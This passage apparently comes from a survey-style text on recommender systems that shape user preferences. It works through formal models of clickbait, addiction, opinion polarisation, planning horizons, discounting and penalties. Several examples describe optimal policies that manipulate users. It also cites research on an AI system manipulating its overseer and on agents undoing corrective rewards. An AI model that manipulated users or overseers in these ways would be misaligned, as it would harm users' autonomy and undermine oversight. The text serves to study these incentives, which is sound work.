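*Influencing Bandits* (Nadkarni, Manjunath and Moharir, 2024) considers a system whose only purpose is to shape preferences. A population has two types of user, where type *i* prefers item *i*, and the system's goal is to make type 1 as common as possible. At each step a user arrives, and the system sees their type and shows them one of the two items. A type-*i* user likes item *j* with probability $b_{ij}$. The balls in an urn represent the share of each type. If the user likes the item, the urn gains a ball of that item's type, and otherwise it gains a ball of the other type.

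Showing item 1 to a type-1 user adds a type-1 ball with probability $b_{11}$. Showing that user item 2 adds one with probability $1-b_{12}$, because disliking item 2 also shifts the population towards type 1. The optimal policy therefore shows item 1 to type-1 users if $b_{11}+b_{12}>1$, and item 2 otherwise. By the same reasoning, it shows item 2 to type-2 users if $b_{21}+b_{22}<1$, and item 1 otherwise.

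Let $d_1$ be the probability that a type-1 user adds a type-2 ball, and $d_2$ the probability that a type-2 user adds a type-1 ball. The expected share of type 1 then approaches

$$\frac{d_2}{d_1+d_2}$$

whatever the share was at the start. Relapse works in the same way. If Bob relapses with probability δ and each attempt to change him succeeds with probability *p*, he spends a fraction *p*/(*p* + δ) of his time influenced.

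Nadkarni and colleagues also analyse a version in which the number of balls stays constant, so preferences never harden. The long-run share is the same, but the population reaches it much faster. With 100 balls at the start and $d_1+d_2=0.7$, about 19% of the initial gap remains after 1,000 users if preferences harden, compared with less than 0.1% if they don't.

The objective does not depend on how many users like what they see, so it can conflict sharply with the momentary-preference reward. In one of the paper's examples, type-1 users like items 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.1, and type-2 users like them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.5. To spread type 1, the system should show everyone item 2. That brings type 1 to about 83% of the population, but users like only about 17% of what they see. Showing all users their favourite item would bring type 1 to only 62.5%, but users would like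 62.5% of what they see.

In another example, the two objectives lead to the same choice. Type-1 users like items 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, and type-2 users like them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.7. If everyone is shown their favourite, users like 85% of the items they are shown in the long run. Showing everyone item 1 raises this to 85.7%, because it leads to more type-1 users, who are easier to please. So a system that only counted likes would also score higher by showing type-2 users the item they like less.

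Khosravi, Paes Leme and colleagues (2025), in *Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits*, come closer to the momentary-preference reward. Their state $z_t$ (they write it as *q*) is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how happy a user is with the platform. Item *i* has a basic reward $r_i$ and an end state $b_i$, which is where the user's state would settle if the platform showed only that item. The expected reward at each step is $r_iz_t$, and the state moves towards $b_i$ at a rate λ:

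$$z_{t+1}=(1-\lambda)z_t+\lambda b_i$$

This form is based on experiments in which Hohnhold and colleagues showed Google users different mixes of ads and measured how the users' willingness to click changed.

If λ is 1, the state depends only on the last item shown, and some optimal sequence repeats a cycle of at most two items. For example, suppose a clickbait item has a basic reward of 1 and an end state of 0.2, and a good item has a basic reward of 0.5 and an end state of 1. Showing only clickbait averages 0.2 per step, and showing only the good item averages 0.5. Alternating between them averages 0.55, because the clickbait is always shown just after the good item has raised the state to 1. If λ is around one divided by the number of steps, or smaller, the platform loses little by treating the state as outside its control.

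For rates in between, the speed of change affects how many steps it takes to break even. Suppose a user's state is 0.5, and an item with a basic reward of 0.6 would keep it there, earning 0.3 per step. Another item has a basic reward of 0.5 but moves the state toward 1, so it earns 0.25 at first and approaches 0.5 per step. At a rate of λ = 0.1, switching to the second item earns more in total over six or more steps. At λ = 0.01, it takes 48 steps.

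This objective scores each step by the user's current state, as the momentary-preference reward does. The model is special because the state multiplies all rewards equally, so a user in any state above 0 ranks the items in the same order. Each of the user's selves in those states would favour endless clickbait if it scored the whole sequence by its own reward function. This is a difficult case for the view that a system should defer to selves who all agree, because none of their reward functions includes the damage that clickbait does to the state.

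Reaching a new preference state is harder when the person chooses from a menu. Agarwal and Brown (2024), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, model a recommender that shows *k* of its *n* items at a time. The person picks each item with a probability proportional to a score $f_i$, which depends on a memory of their past choices in which recent ones count for more. Let $x_i$ be the share of choices that the recommender wants item *i* to receive. It can produce these shares immediately if and only if, for every item,

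$$\frac{k\,x_i/f_i}{\sum_j x_j/f_j}\le 1$$

The left side is the fraction of menus in which the item would have to appear. Suppose each menu contains two of three items, and the recommender wants people to choose the third item half the time. If its score is half that of each other item, it would have to appear in 133% of menus. Even if it appears in every menu, people choose it only a third of the time. If familiarity later raises its score to twice that of each other item, they choose it two-thirds of the time. The recommender may therefore be able to reach a target after some steering even if it can't reach it today.

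Agarwal and Brown prove that if scores rise roughly in line with familiarity, a recommender can learn to do nearly as well as almost any fixed set of choice shares. For arbitrary preferences, they prove that it is NP-hard to find the reward of the best set of shares that can sustain itself, so no efficient method is known. In their model, the recommender's reward depends on which item the person picks and can change over time for outside reasons, such as the price of advertising. The person's preferences affect the reward only through their choices, so their satisfaction does not itself add to the reward.

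### When engagement has too much weight

Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer systems with feedback, offers another way to ask whether preferences settle down. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) describe users, creators and the recommender as three systems whose states respond to one another. What users do changes what the recommender shows, which changes both the users and the content creators make. They note that most recommenders are not designed this way, and that those based on reinforcement learning remain largely experimental.

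*Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) works out when the feedback loop between a recommender and its users' opinions is stable. Users hold opinions on several topics and influence one another, while an anchor pulls them towards their inner beliefs. The recommender chooses a position to show each user on each topic. Its objective rewards engagement, measured as the product of the user's opinion and the recommended position. It also penalises extreme opinions, deviations from where opinions would settle without the recommender, strong recommendations, and large differences between what neighbours see.

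For a single opinion *x* and recommendation *u*, with the natural resting point at 0, the cost at each moment is

$$Qx^2-wxu+eu^2$$

Here *w* is the weight on engagement, *e* the weight on strong recommendations, and *Q* the combined weight on extreme opinions and deviations. For a given opinion, the cheapest recommendation is $u=wx/(2e)$, which leaves a cost of

$$\left(Q-\frac{w^2}{4e}\right)x^2$$

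More extreme opinions bring the recommender a net gain if $w^2>4eQ$ and a net loss if $w^2<4eQ$, so in the second case it has a reason to keep opinions moderate. With many users and topics, Mariano and Frasca prove a sufficient condition of the same form, which compares the largest engagement weight with the smallest of the other weights.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows what can go wrong at the boundary. When *Q* = 9, *e* = 1 and *w* = 6, the cost is exactly $(3x-u)^2$. The optimal recommender always shows content three times as extreme as the user's current opinion, which keeps the cost at 0. Opinions change at a rate of −2*x* + *u*, which equals *x* when *u* = 3*x*, so they grow exponentially while the cost stays at 0. In another of their examples, recommendation policies can bring the cost arbitrarily close to a lower limit, but none reaches it.

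Reaching the boundary doesn't always cause instability. With *Q* = 1 and *w* = 2, the optimal recommendation matches the user's opinion, which then shrinks towards 0. The runaway growth also depends on there being no limit to how extreme opinions and content can be, and in reality there would be one.

The engagement term is a momentary-preference reward, since it scores each recommendation by the user's opinion at that moment. The designers add the other terms to restrain it. A follow-up paper, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026), keeps the weights within the safe range, where opinions converge to a steady state that is optimal for the objective. This steady state generally differs from where opinions would have settled without recommendations, so a stable system can still permanently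 change its users' opinions.

### Users who resist

In most of these models, people respond to recommendations but don't try to protect their opinions. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who click less when they notice that their opinions have drifted. A click pulls the user's opinion towards the recommended content. Without a click, the opinion moves back towards a mixture of the user's innate opinion and their neighbours' opinions. Whenever the user's current opinion differs from their innate one by more than some tolerance, they divide their probability of clicking by a fixed factor.

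If the recommendations and the neighbours' opinions are far enough from the user's innate opinion, the probability of clicking provably falls to zero in the long run. Suppose a user has no neighbours and an innate opinion of 0, and the platform always recommends content at 1. Each click moves the user's opinion to 0.4 plus a fifth of its current value, and each step without a click reduces it to a third of its current value. A user who always clicked would approach 0.5. But if the user tolerates a drift of only 0.3 from their innate opinion and halves their probability of clicking each time they exceed it, every click triggers another halving. If the user is certain to click at first, the tenth click comes after 1,023 steps on average.

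For a platform paid by the click, this is almost as bad as losing the user. By resisting, the user also misses content they would have enjoyed. Suppose each click is worth 0.5 to the passive user once their opinion has settled at 0.5. In the long run, resisting is then better for users who put more weight on preserving their opinion than on enjoying the content.

Resistance limits the platform's influence but doesn't rule it out. In this example, the platform could recommend content at just under 0.6, and the user's opinion would settle just below 0.3. That is within the tolerance, and the user would never click less. Neighbours who keep clicking can also pass on the platform's influence.

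The larger assumption is that the user keeps comparing their current opinion with their innate one. Influenced Bob does not, since he scores conspiracy content at 100 and would not want to click less. Someone who compares today's opinion only with last week's could miss a slow drift.

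## When the payoff changes over time

The break-even formulas assume that once a change is complete, the person gives every later step the same score. Real payoffs can drift as a new hobby loses its novelty, regret builds up, or a user slowly stops trusting a feed. With a constant payoff, a longer planning horizon can turn influence from the worse choice into the better one, but never the reverse. With a changing payoff, it can do either. Researchers have disagreed about how far ahead a system should plan.

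### Three effects of a longer horizon

Carroll and colleagues describe three effects of a longer horizon. Any one kind of influence may show all of them, some or none.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If a change takes 20 steps, a system trained on ten-step interactions never completes it, so it never learns what reward the change would bring. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives addiction as an example. A recommender can't make someone addicted in a single step, but one that optimises over many steps could do so through many small pushes. A longer horizon never removes a possibility, because anything a system can do in five steps it can also do in the first five steps of fifty.

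A longer horizon also allows more time for slow gains to make up for the reward lost in changing the person's preferences. This is why Bob's system shows him conspiracy content when the horizon is three steps but not when it is two.

A longer horizon can also stop influence from being optimal, if the influence raises the reward now but lowers it later. A short horizon includes only the gain, whereas a longer one also includes the loss.

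A running total captures the last two effects. Let $d_t$ be the reward at step *t* if the system influences the person, minus the reward at the same step if it leaves them alone. Over H steps, the advantage of influence is

$$A_H=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}d_t$$

Influencing the person's preferences yields more reward than leaving them alone whenever the running total $A_H$ is positive. This total starts below zero and rises above it when the gain is slow, but starts above zero and falls when the harm is delayed.

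### Clickbait

Carroll and colleagues use clickbait as an example of delayed harm. A misleading headline gets more engagement than ordinary news, but it leaves the reader disillusioned with the recommendations. The following numbers are illustrative.

| Reader's preferences when the system acts | System shows news | System shows clickbait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusting | Scores 5; reader stays trusting | Scores 8; reader becomes disillusioned |
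| Disillusioned | Scores 1; reader becomes trusting again | Scores 0; reader stays disillusioned |

Showing news counts as doing nothing here. Carroll and colleagues chose it because a recommender that ranks items by upvotes would probably show news by default, though they admit the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

Over one step, clickbait earns 8 and news earns 5. Over two steps, clickbait followed by news earns 8 + 1 = 9, while news followed by clickbait earns 5 + 8 = 13. With three or more steps left, showing clickbait now gains 3 points but loses 4 on the next step, because a disillusioned reader scores the next news item at 1 instead of 5. That item restores the reader's trust, so later scores are unaffected. Clickbait is therefore optimal only on the last step.

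A recommender that maximizes only its next reward can earn less over time than one that shows only news. It shows clickbait when the reader is trusting and news when the reader is disillusioned, so it alternates between the two and averages 4.5 points per step. Showing only news averages 5. With discounting and no end date, clickbait is optimal when the 3 points gained immediately exceed the 4γ lost at the next step, so the discount factor γ must be below 0.75.

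YouTube tried longer horizons partly for this reason, and Carroll and colleagues report that the test succeeded. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) models the same conflict formally. In its model, dissatisfied users may disengage, and the content with the highest immediate reward may not be the content most likely to keep them. An efficient algorithm can find the best policy if each item's expected reward is linearly related to its effect on satisfaction, given some natural assumptions about the complexity of users' engagement patterns.

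Even with a longer horizon, the system counts only harms that eventually lower the reward. Harm to a user may count for little if losing that user would barely reduce the reward. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user, who leave the first time they dislike a recommendation. Users of the first type like category 1 with probability 0.95 and category 2 with probability 0.79. For the second type, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.81.

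A recommender that looks one step ahead always shows category 2, which about 80% of users like, and gets about 4.01 likes per user before they leave. The optimal long-term policy always shows category 1 and gets 9.55. It raises the expected number of likes from 3.76 to 19 for the first type of user but lowers it from 4.26 to 0.11 for the second type, nine in ten of whom leave after the first item. No one's preferences change in this model, but it shows that a system that plans further ahead can serve some users worse.

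### Why researchers disagree about short horizons

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, make the case for short horizons. They consider a recommender whose designers measure how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve by predicting better, or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. Changing the users only improves later predictions, so a system that optimises the current step alone gains nothing from it. (They also found that some learners set up to be short-sighted did not behave that way.)

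The argument is sound, and the recursion for $V_h$ gives the same result, because the person's next preferences affect only future reward.

A short-sighted system may still change people as a side effect. The one-step recommender in the clickbait example disillusions readers, even though this lowers its reward on the next step, because it considers only the current step. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence includes such side effects, while Krueger and colleagues are concerned with changes that improve the system's own performance. A one-step horizon therefore solves the problem only under Krueger and colleagues' narrower definition.

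In a simulation from *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022), users become more interested in whatever topics they see, so a recommender can change their preferences as a side effect, with little planning. Even a recommender that picks articles at random causes some drift. An accurate one causes faster drift because it shows the same users the same topics more often.

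Part of the disagreement also comes from when the reward is measured. *Agent Incentives* (2021) analyses a recommender that makes a single decision and still has an incentive to influence its user's opinions, because the posts change those opinions, which then affect the clicks the system receives as its reward. The momentary-preference reward instead scores each step by the preferences the person had before the action. Over a single step, this difference can reverse the result. For example, Bob scores his first conspiracy video at −100 by the preferences he had before watching it, but at 100 by the preferences he has afterwards.

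The same issue arises when a designer replaces long-term rewards with human judgment. *MONA* (2025) describes training that optimises one step at a time, with an overseer scoring each action by how well they expect it to turn out. The system is then indifferent to rewards from its later actions, but it still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer, for example by making them believe that an action will turn out well. This manipulation happens before the overseer gives the score, so shortening the horizon further can't remove the incentive.

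Both recommendations therefore have a rationale, since shortening the horizon removes changes that raise reward later, and lengthening it removes changes that lower reward later. But one system may be capable of both kinds of change. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that stops showing clickbait when its horizon grows, but then learns how to make its users addicted.

Whether any horizon avoids both problems depends on the payoffs. Suppose a recommender looks H steps ahead each time it acts. A misleading headline gains 3 points at once and loses 1 point at every later step, so the recommender avoids it if H is at least 5. Suppose it could also make a slow change like the five-step version of Bob's, which becomes worthwhile when H reaches 12. Any horizon from 5 to 11 then avoids both. But if the headline loses only 0.2 points at each later step, the recommender avoids it only when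 H is at least 17. In that case no horizon avoids both, and from 12 to 15 steps both are worthwhile.

### Regimes and the order in which they occur

For a given horizon, Carroll and colleagues put each kind of influence into one of three regimes: impossible, possible but not optimal, or optimal. Influence is "optimal" here if at least one optimal policy uses it, which is a weaker condition than an influence incentive.

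As the horizon grows, a kind of influence can pass through several regimes in turn. The examples so far already cover several sequences:

| Regimes as the horizon grows | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Possible but never optimal | A permanent change after which Bob scores every step at 5 |
| Possible but not optimal, then optimal | Conspiracy content for Bob, which becomes optimal at three steps |
| Impossible, then possible but not optimal, then optimal | The two-step change with payoffs of 1, −10 and 10, which becomes optimal at five steps |
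| Optimal, then possible but not optimal | Clickbait for a recommender that looks one step ahead, then two or more |

Carroll and colleagues expect many kinds of influence to follow the third row. At first there is too little time to make the change, then enough to make it but not to benefit from it, and after that making the change is worthwhile.

Once influence is possible at one horizon, it stays possible at every longer one. A sequence of regimes can therefore include "impossible" only at the start. After that, it alternates between "optimal" and "possible but not optimal", starting with either. This allows 15 sequences of up to four regimes, but the paper's table, which it describes as exhaustive, lists only 12. In one of the missing sequences, influence starts as optimal, stops being optimal and then becomes optimal again. This happens, for example, if influence gains 1 point on the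 first step, loses 2 on the second, gains 2 on the third and makes no difference afterwards.

The researchers consider sequences of more than four regimes very unlikely in practice, although the mathematics does not limit the number of switches.

### A gain that fades

Their most detailed example passes through four regimes. At the first step, a system either leaves a person alone for good or commits to influencing them. A person who is left alone scores every step at 1. A person who is influenced scores the first two steps at −10, while they still have their original preferences. Under their new preferences, they score the third step at 9 and each later step one point lower, so the score reaches 0 at the 12th step and is negative after that.

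With a horizon of one step, the influence is impossible, because the preferences change only after the second action. For H ≥ 2, the total from influence is

$$-20+\sum_{t=2}^{H-1}(11-t)=-\tfrac12H^2+\tfrac{23}{2}H-41$$

Leaving the person alone earns H. Subtracting H from the formula and multiplying by −2 shows that influence earns more when

$$H^2-21H+82<0$$

The roots are $(21\pm\sqrt{113})/2$, or about 5.2 and 15.8. Influence is therefore optimal for horizons from 6 to 15 and for no others.

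| Horizon | Total if left alone | Total if influenced | Advantage of influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | −20 | −22 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 24 | 14 |
| 11 | 11 | 25 | 14 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | 4 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | −1 |

The advantage of influencing the person stops growing before their scores become negative. At the 11th step their score is 1, the same as if the system had left them alone, so that step adds nothing to the advantage. Each later step reduces it, first by 1 point, then 2, then 3.

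A summary table in the paper gives a formula that makes each later reward one point lower than in the worked equations. If the two steps at −10 stay the same, the lower rewards would make influence strictly better only for horizons from 7 to 12, with ties at 6 and 13. The four regimes would still occur in the same order, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion.

Testing this system at only a few horizons could easily mislead someone. Tests at 5 and 20 steps would show that influence is suboptimal at both, and would miss the whole range between them where it is optimal. Tests at 3, 4 and 5 steps would show influence falling short by less each time, which would correctly suggest that a longer horizon makes it optimal.

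### The same case with a discount factor

Researchers often treat a discount factor as a horizon without a sharp cutoff. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), for example, uses one to model how far ahead a user thinks while trying to steer a recommendation algorithm. Users with a short "effective horizon" fully engage with tempting content and may regret it, while those with a long enough one spend only a fixed number of steps teaching the algorithm what they really prefer. Only one threshold matters in that result, so calling the discount factor a horizon does little harm.

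The fading gain has two thresholds, and the comparison fails. Let the interaction go on without end, and discount each step by γ. Compared with leaving the person alone, influence loses 11 points on each of the first two steps, then gains 8, 7, 6 and so on. Its discounted advantage is

$$-11(1+\gamma)+\gamma^2\left[\frac{8}{1-\gamma}-\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]$$

The bracket is the discounted value of a sequence that starts at 8 and falls by 1 at each step. To find the sign of the whole expression, multiply it by $(1-\gamma)^2$, which is positive:

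$$-11+11\gamma+19\gamma^2-20\gamma^3$$

This is −11 at γ = 0, rises to a peak of about −0.2 near γ = 0.85, and falls to −1 as γ approaches 1. It is always negative, so no discount factor makes influence optimal. At γ = 0.85, influence is worth about −2.4 and leaving the person alone is worth about 6.7. The gap between the two is smallest at γ of about 0.8, where it is 7 points.

This happens because discounting is equivalent to ending the interaction at random. With γ = 0.85, the average interaction lasts about 6.7 steps. Influence would win by 4 points over exactly six steps and by 8 over exactly seven. With random endings, however, 56% of interactions end within five steps, before influence has made up for its early losses, and these lower its expected advantage by 6.7 points. The 36% that last from 6 to 15 steps raise it by 3.4. The remaining 9% lower it by another 5.9, because some last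 much longer and the person's scores keep falling. Overall, the expected advantage of influence is about −9.1 points.

Converting γ into 1/(1 − γ) steps suggests an incentive here that doesn't exist, whereas it could hide a real one when the payoff was constant and the change was slow.

The example relies on scores that fall forever, which no real person's would. If they instead stop falling at 0, influence is optimal over every fixed horizon from 6 to 24 steps and ties at 25, but no discount factor makes it optimal. It comes closest at a γ of roughly 0.91, where it falls about 0.6 points short. If the scores stop falling at 1, the same score as when the system leaves the person alone, influence keeps its 14-point advantage however long the fixed horizon gets, and any discount factor above about 0.872 makes it optimal. The result that no discount factor makes influence optimal therefore holds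 when the scores settle at 0 but not when they settle at 1, so a modeller who uses discounting needs to consider where they eventually settle.

Using a fixed discount factor also requires assumptions about how a person values sequences of events. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an endless walk along the side of a cliff, on a high, middle or low path. A person values staying on the low path at 100, the high path at 50 and the middle path at 0. The walker can jump down a level but can't climb back up. The person also puts reasonable-looking values on several routes that end on the low path.

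If we choose rewards to match the low path and those routes, using γ = 0.9, the model assigns −30 to the high path and −20 to the middle path. It therefore wrongly ranks the middle path above the high path, and the same happens at every fixed γ. The paper solves this by letting the discount factor depend on the state and action. It also notes that small changes in γ can change values substantially. For example, raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant reward by more than 10%.

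### Episode length and planning depth

The horizon can mean either the length of an episode or how far ahead a system plans before each action. Carroll and colleagues mostly use the first meaning and compare the two in an appendix.

In the clickbait example, the optimal policy for a ten-step episode shows news nine times and then clickbait once, because the reader's disillusionment comes too late to lower any score. A longer episode only delays the clickbait. A system that makes a new plan at every step, with a planning depth of ten, never shows clickbait. Each of its plans ends in clickbait, but it carries out only the first action, which is news, before planning again. With a planning depth of one, the current step is also the last step of the plan, so a trusting reader always gets clickbait.

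The distinction also affects what counts as influence. In a one-step episode, the new preferences are never used to score anything, so strictly speaking no policy influences anyone. Carroll and colleagues' claim that influence can be optimal even with a horizon of one therefore makes most sense for a system that repeatedly looks one step ahead, and whose readers remain disillusioned during the following steps.

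When the gain fades, the two meanings of a horizon give different results if the system can choose when to start changing the person's preferences. Suppose the system can delay the change, and the new scores begin to fall only after the change.

| How the system decides | When it changes the person |
| --- | --- |
| It chooses once, at the start of H steps | If H is from 6 to 15 |
| It may start at any point in an episode of H steps | If H is 6 or more |
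| It replans at every step, looking H steps ahead | If H is from 6 to 10, with a tie at 11 |
| It discounts rewards, with no end date | Never |

In a long episode, the system waits until 10 or 11 steps remain and then changes the person's preferences, which gains 14 points. This removes the upper limit of 15, which existed only because the system had to decide at the beginning.

When the system replans, there is again an upper limit on the planning depth at which it changes the person's preferences, but for a different reason. At a depth of 12, a plan that starts the change now gains 13 points, while one that waits one or two steps gains 14, so the system keeps waiting each time it replans. At a depth of 10, waiting would only shorten the profitable period, so it starts at once.

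That decision can turn out badly even by the system's own measure. Over the ten steps in its plan, changing the person earns 24 points and leaving them alone earns 10. But if the interaction lasts 40 steps, changing them earns a total of −381, compared with 40 for leaving them alone. A system that planned five or 20 steps ahead would have avoided this. An intermediate planning depth is the most harmful here because the plan includes the benefit but almost none of the decline.

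Discounting can't produce this kind of delay. In an endless interaction, waiting *n* steps before the change multiplies the change's advantage by $\gamma^n$. Waiting therefore shrinks the gain if the advantage is positive, and if it is negative, waiting shrinks the loss but never starting avoids it entirely.

### An optimum that never settles

In the fading example, influence stops being optimal when the horizon reaches 16 steps and never becomes optimal again at longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues also construct an example, which they call contrived, in which influence keeps switching between optimal and not optimal as the horizon grows, without ever settling.

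At the first step, the system either leaves a person alone or permanently changes their preferences. If it changes them, it earns a reward of 1 at every step. If it leaves them alone, it earns ε, a number between 0 and 1, at the first step, and its reward then alternates between 2 and 0.

| Horizon | Total if left alone | Total if influenced | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ε | 1 | Influence |
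| 2 | 2 + ε | 2 | Leave alone |
| 3 | 2 + ε | 3 | Influence |
| 4 | 4 + ε | 4 | Leave alone |
| 5 | 4 + ε | 5 | Influence |

Over an odd number of steps, influence wins by 1 − ε. Over an even number, leaving the person alone wins by ε. (At a horizon of one, the change again comes too late to count as influence.)

Theorem 1 doesn't apply, because the long-run averages are equal. Influencing the person earns an average of 1 per step at every horizon. Over H steps, leaving the person alone earns a total of H + ε if H is even and H − 1 + ε if H is odd, so its average also approaches 1 as H grows.

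Discounting does settle the choice. With no end date, leaving the person alone is worth

$$\varepsilon+2\gamma+2\gamma^3+2\gamma^5+\cdots=\varepsilon+\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

and influence is worth 1/(1 − γ), which equals $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma^2)$. Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\varepsilon-\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}=\varepsilon-\frac{1}{1+\gamma}$$

Leaving the person alone is better if ε is greater than 1/(1 + γ), and influence is better if ε is smaller.

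If an interaction ends with probability 1 − γ after each step, this fraction, 1/(1 + γ), is the probability that it lasts an odd number of steps. Influence gains 1 − ε in those cases and loses ε in the others, so its expected advantage is the probability of an odd length minus ε. The probability of an odd length is always above one half, because the interaction is more likely to end after step one than after step two, after step three than after step four, and so on.

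If ε is at most 0.5, influence is therefore optimal at every discount factor γ below 1. If ε is larger, influence is optimal when γ is below 1/ε − 1, and leaving the person alone is optimal when γ is above it. With ε = 0.8, for example, the threshold is γ = 0.25.

In any finite model, the best policy stops changing once γ is close enough to 1, but when the averages tie, it may keep changing as a fixed horizon gets longer. A discounted calculation combines odd and even lengths and gives one answer for each γ except at the switching point. A system that stops after a known number of steps uses only one length, so adding a step can reverse its choice.

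## What it takes to remove the incentive

Changing the horizon removes some incentives to influence people but creates others. A designer can also change what earns reward, either by adding a penalty or by replacing the momentary-preference reward altogether. The designer can use the break-even condition to work out how large the penalty has to be, and can test replacement objectives on the examples of Bob and others.

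### A one-off penalty

Suppose a designer subtracts a penalty P when the system changes Bob's preferences. Over H steps, changing him earns −100 − P + 100(H − 1), and leaving him alone earns 10H. Influence earns more when

$$H>\frac{200+P}{90}$$

A fixed penalty therefore only postpones the incentive. A penalty of 1,000 moves the break-even horizon from 2.22 steps to 13.3, and a penalty of 10,000 moves it to 113.3. To remove the incentive over H steps, the penalty must be at least 90H − 200. At H = 100 that is 8,800, which brings the score for the first step down to −8,900. For a change that takes *k* steps, the penalty must be at least

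$$(H-k)(r_1-r_0)-k(r_0-c)$$

which is everything the system gains after the change, minus what it gives up during it.

A designer can calculate this amount instead of guessing it. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) shows how to do this for an agent whose reward function will change at a set time. Just after the change, the agent gets a one-off "corrective reward" equal to the most it could have expected to earn from then on under the old function, minus what it now expects to earn under the new one. The paper proves that, with this reward, the agent acts optimally for the old function before the change and for the new one afterwards.

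In one example, a robot at a concert venue gives wristbands to adults at the door and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. A human checks the ID of 1% of guests. If both jobs earn reward, the robot's best policy is to give everyone a wristband, which earns an average of 0.99 per guest, compared with about 0.50 for giving wristbands only to guests who look old enough. The corrective reward cancels the gain from selling extra drinks, so the robot goes back to judging guests by how old they look.

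The same correction removes the incentive to change Bob when there are 100 steps in total. After the first exposure, 99 steps remain. Over those steps, the AI could earn 990 under natural Bob's reward function and 9,900 under influenced Bob's, so the correction is 990 − 9,900 = −8,910. Changing him then earns −100 + 9,900 − 8,910 = 890, compared with 1,000 for leaving him alone. The difference of 110 is natural Bob's loss on the first step, where the reward is −100 instead of 10.

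The correction has to grow with the horizon, but the margin for error stays the same size. With 100 steps, the incentive returns if the designer underestimates influenced Bob's future reward by more than about 1.1%. With 1,000 steps, it returns if the underestimate exceeds about 0.11%. Armstrong and O'Rourke also point out that the correction is unstable, because an agent would expect to neither gain nor lose reward by deleting it.

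### Objections that grow with the horizon

Natural Bob could impose the penalty himself by lowering his first score as the horizon grows, but Carroll and colleagues point out that influenced Bob could then raise his own scores in return. With H = 100 and a first score of −8,900, the two policies tie. If influenced Bob raises his score per step from 100 to 101, influence is ahead by 99 points, and natural Bob must lower his first score to −8,999 to restore the tie. He must lower it by another 99 for each further point that influenced Bob adds per step.

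A cap on scores would stop this escalation. Natural Bob could then give the top score to being left alone, which would protect him just as rescaling both reward functions did. But if Bob had started out influenced, he could protect his influenced self in the same way, so a cap favours whichever self Bob starts with.

Natural Bob's objection could also be honest instead of strategic. He scores every exposure at −100, including those after he has come to believe in conspiracies. If his first score covered all 100 exposures, it would be −10,000, which is low enough. The same is true at any horizon H, because the total for influence would always be −100H + 100(H − 1) = −100.

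Natural Bob's honest objections don't remove the incentive if influenced Bob also scores the future honestly. Suppose that at each step, Bob's current self scores that step plus all the steps after it. Leaving Bob alone for 100 steps then earns 10 × (100 + 99 + … + 1) = 50,500. Under constant exposure, natural Bob gives one score of −10,000, but influenced Bob's 99 scores total 100 × (99 + 98 + … + 1) = 495,000. Influencing Bob still earns far more, and the break-even horizon rises only from 2.22 to 3.44 steps. Honest objections protect Bob only if natural Bob alone scores the future, which is close to scoring everything by his starting preferences.

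### A charge for every step

A designer can also penalize the system for every step that Bob spends influenced. A penalty of *p* reduces his score on those steps from 100 to 100 − *p*. Once *p* reaches $r_1-r_0$, which is 90, the later steps score no higher than they would if the system left him alone, so it never makes up the loss on the first step. This removes the incentive at every horizon and discount factor.

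If the penalty is slightly too small, the incentive still appears, but only at longer horizons. With a penalty of 80, influencing the person earns more reward once the horizon exceeds 12 steps, and with a penalty of 89, once it exceeds 111. So the designer no longer needs to know the horizon, but does need a good estimate of how much more one self scores than another, which nobody knows how to measure.

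The penalty also applies to changes that would have happened anyway, so it can create an influence incentive of its own. Suppose a teenager scores each step at 10 and, if left alone, will outgrow his current taste after 20 steps and score each later step at 100. The system can hold him back without any deduction from its reward. To be safe, the designer sets the penalty at 100 per step. Each step after he matures now earns 0, so over 100 steps the system earns 200 if it lets him mature and 1,000 if it holds him back.

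One answer is to penalise only departures from how the person's preferences would have evolved. Carroll and colleagues tried a version of this in 2022 with simulated users. Their penalised recommender added up three scores for each item a user chose: one from the user's current preferences, one from their starting preferences, and one from the preferences they would have had with random recommendations. All three had equal weight. Over ten steps, the average totals were:

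| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimises the next step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Optimises the long term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Optimises the long term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%, but it also led users to choose things they would have approved of under other preferences they might have had. The researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulation, so it is weak evidence of how large either effect would be on a real platform. They also warn that the method penalises harmless changes, and that penalising every departure from the starting preferences would give a system an incentive to keep people's preferences from changing.

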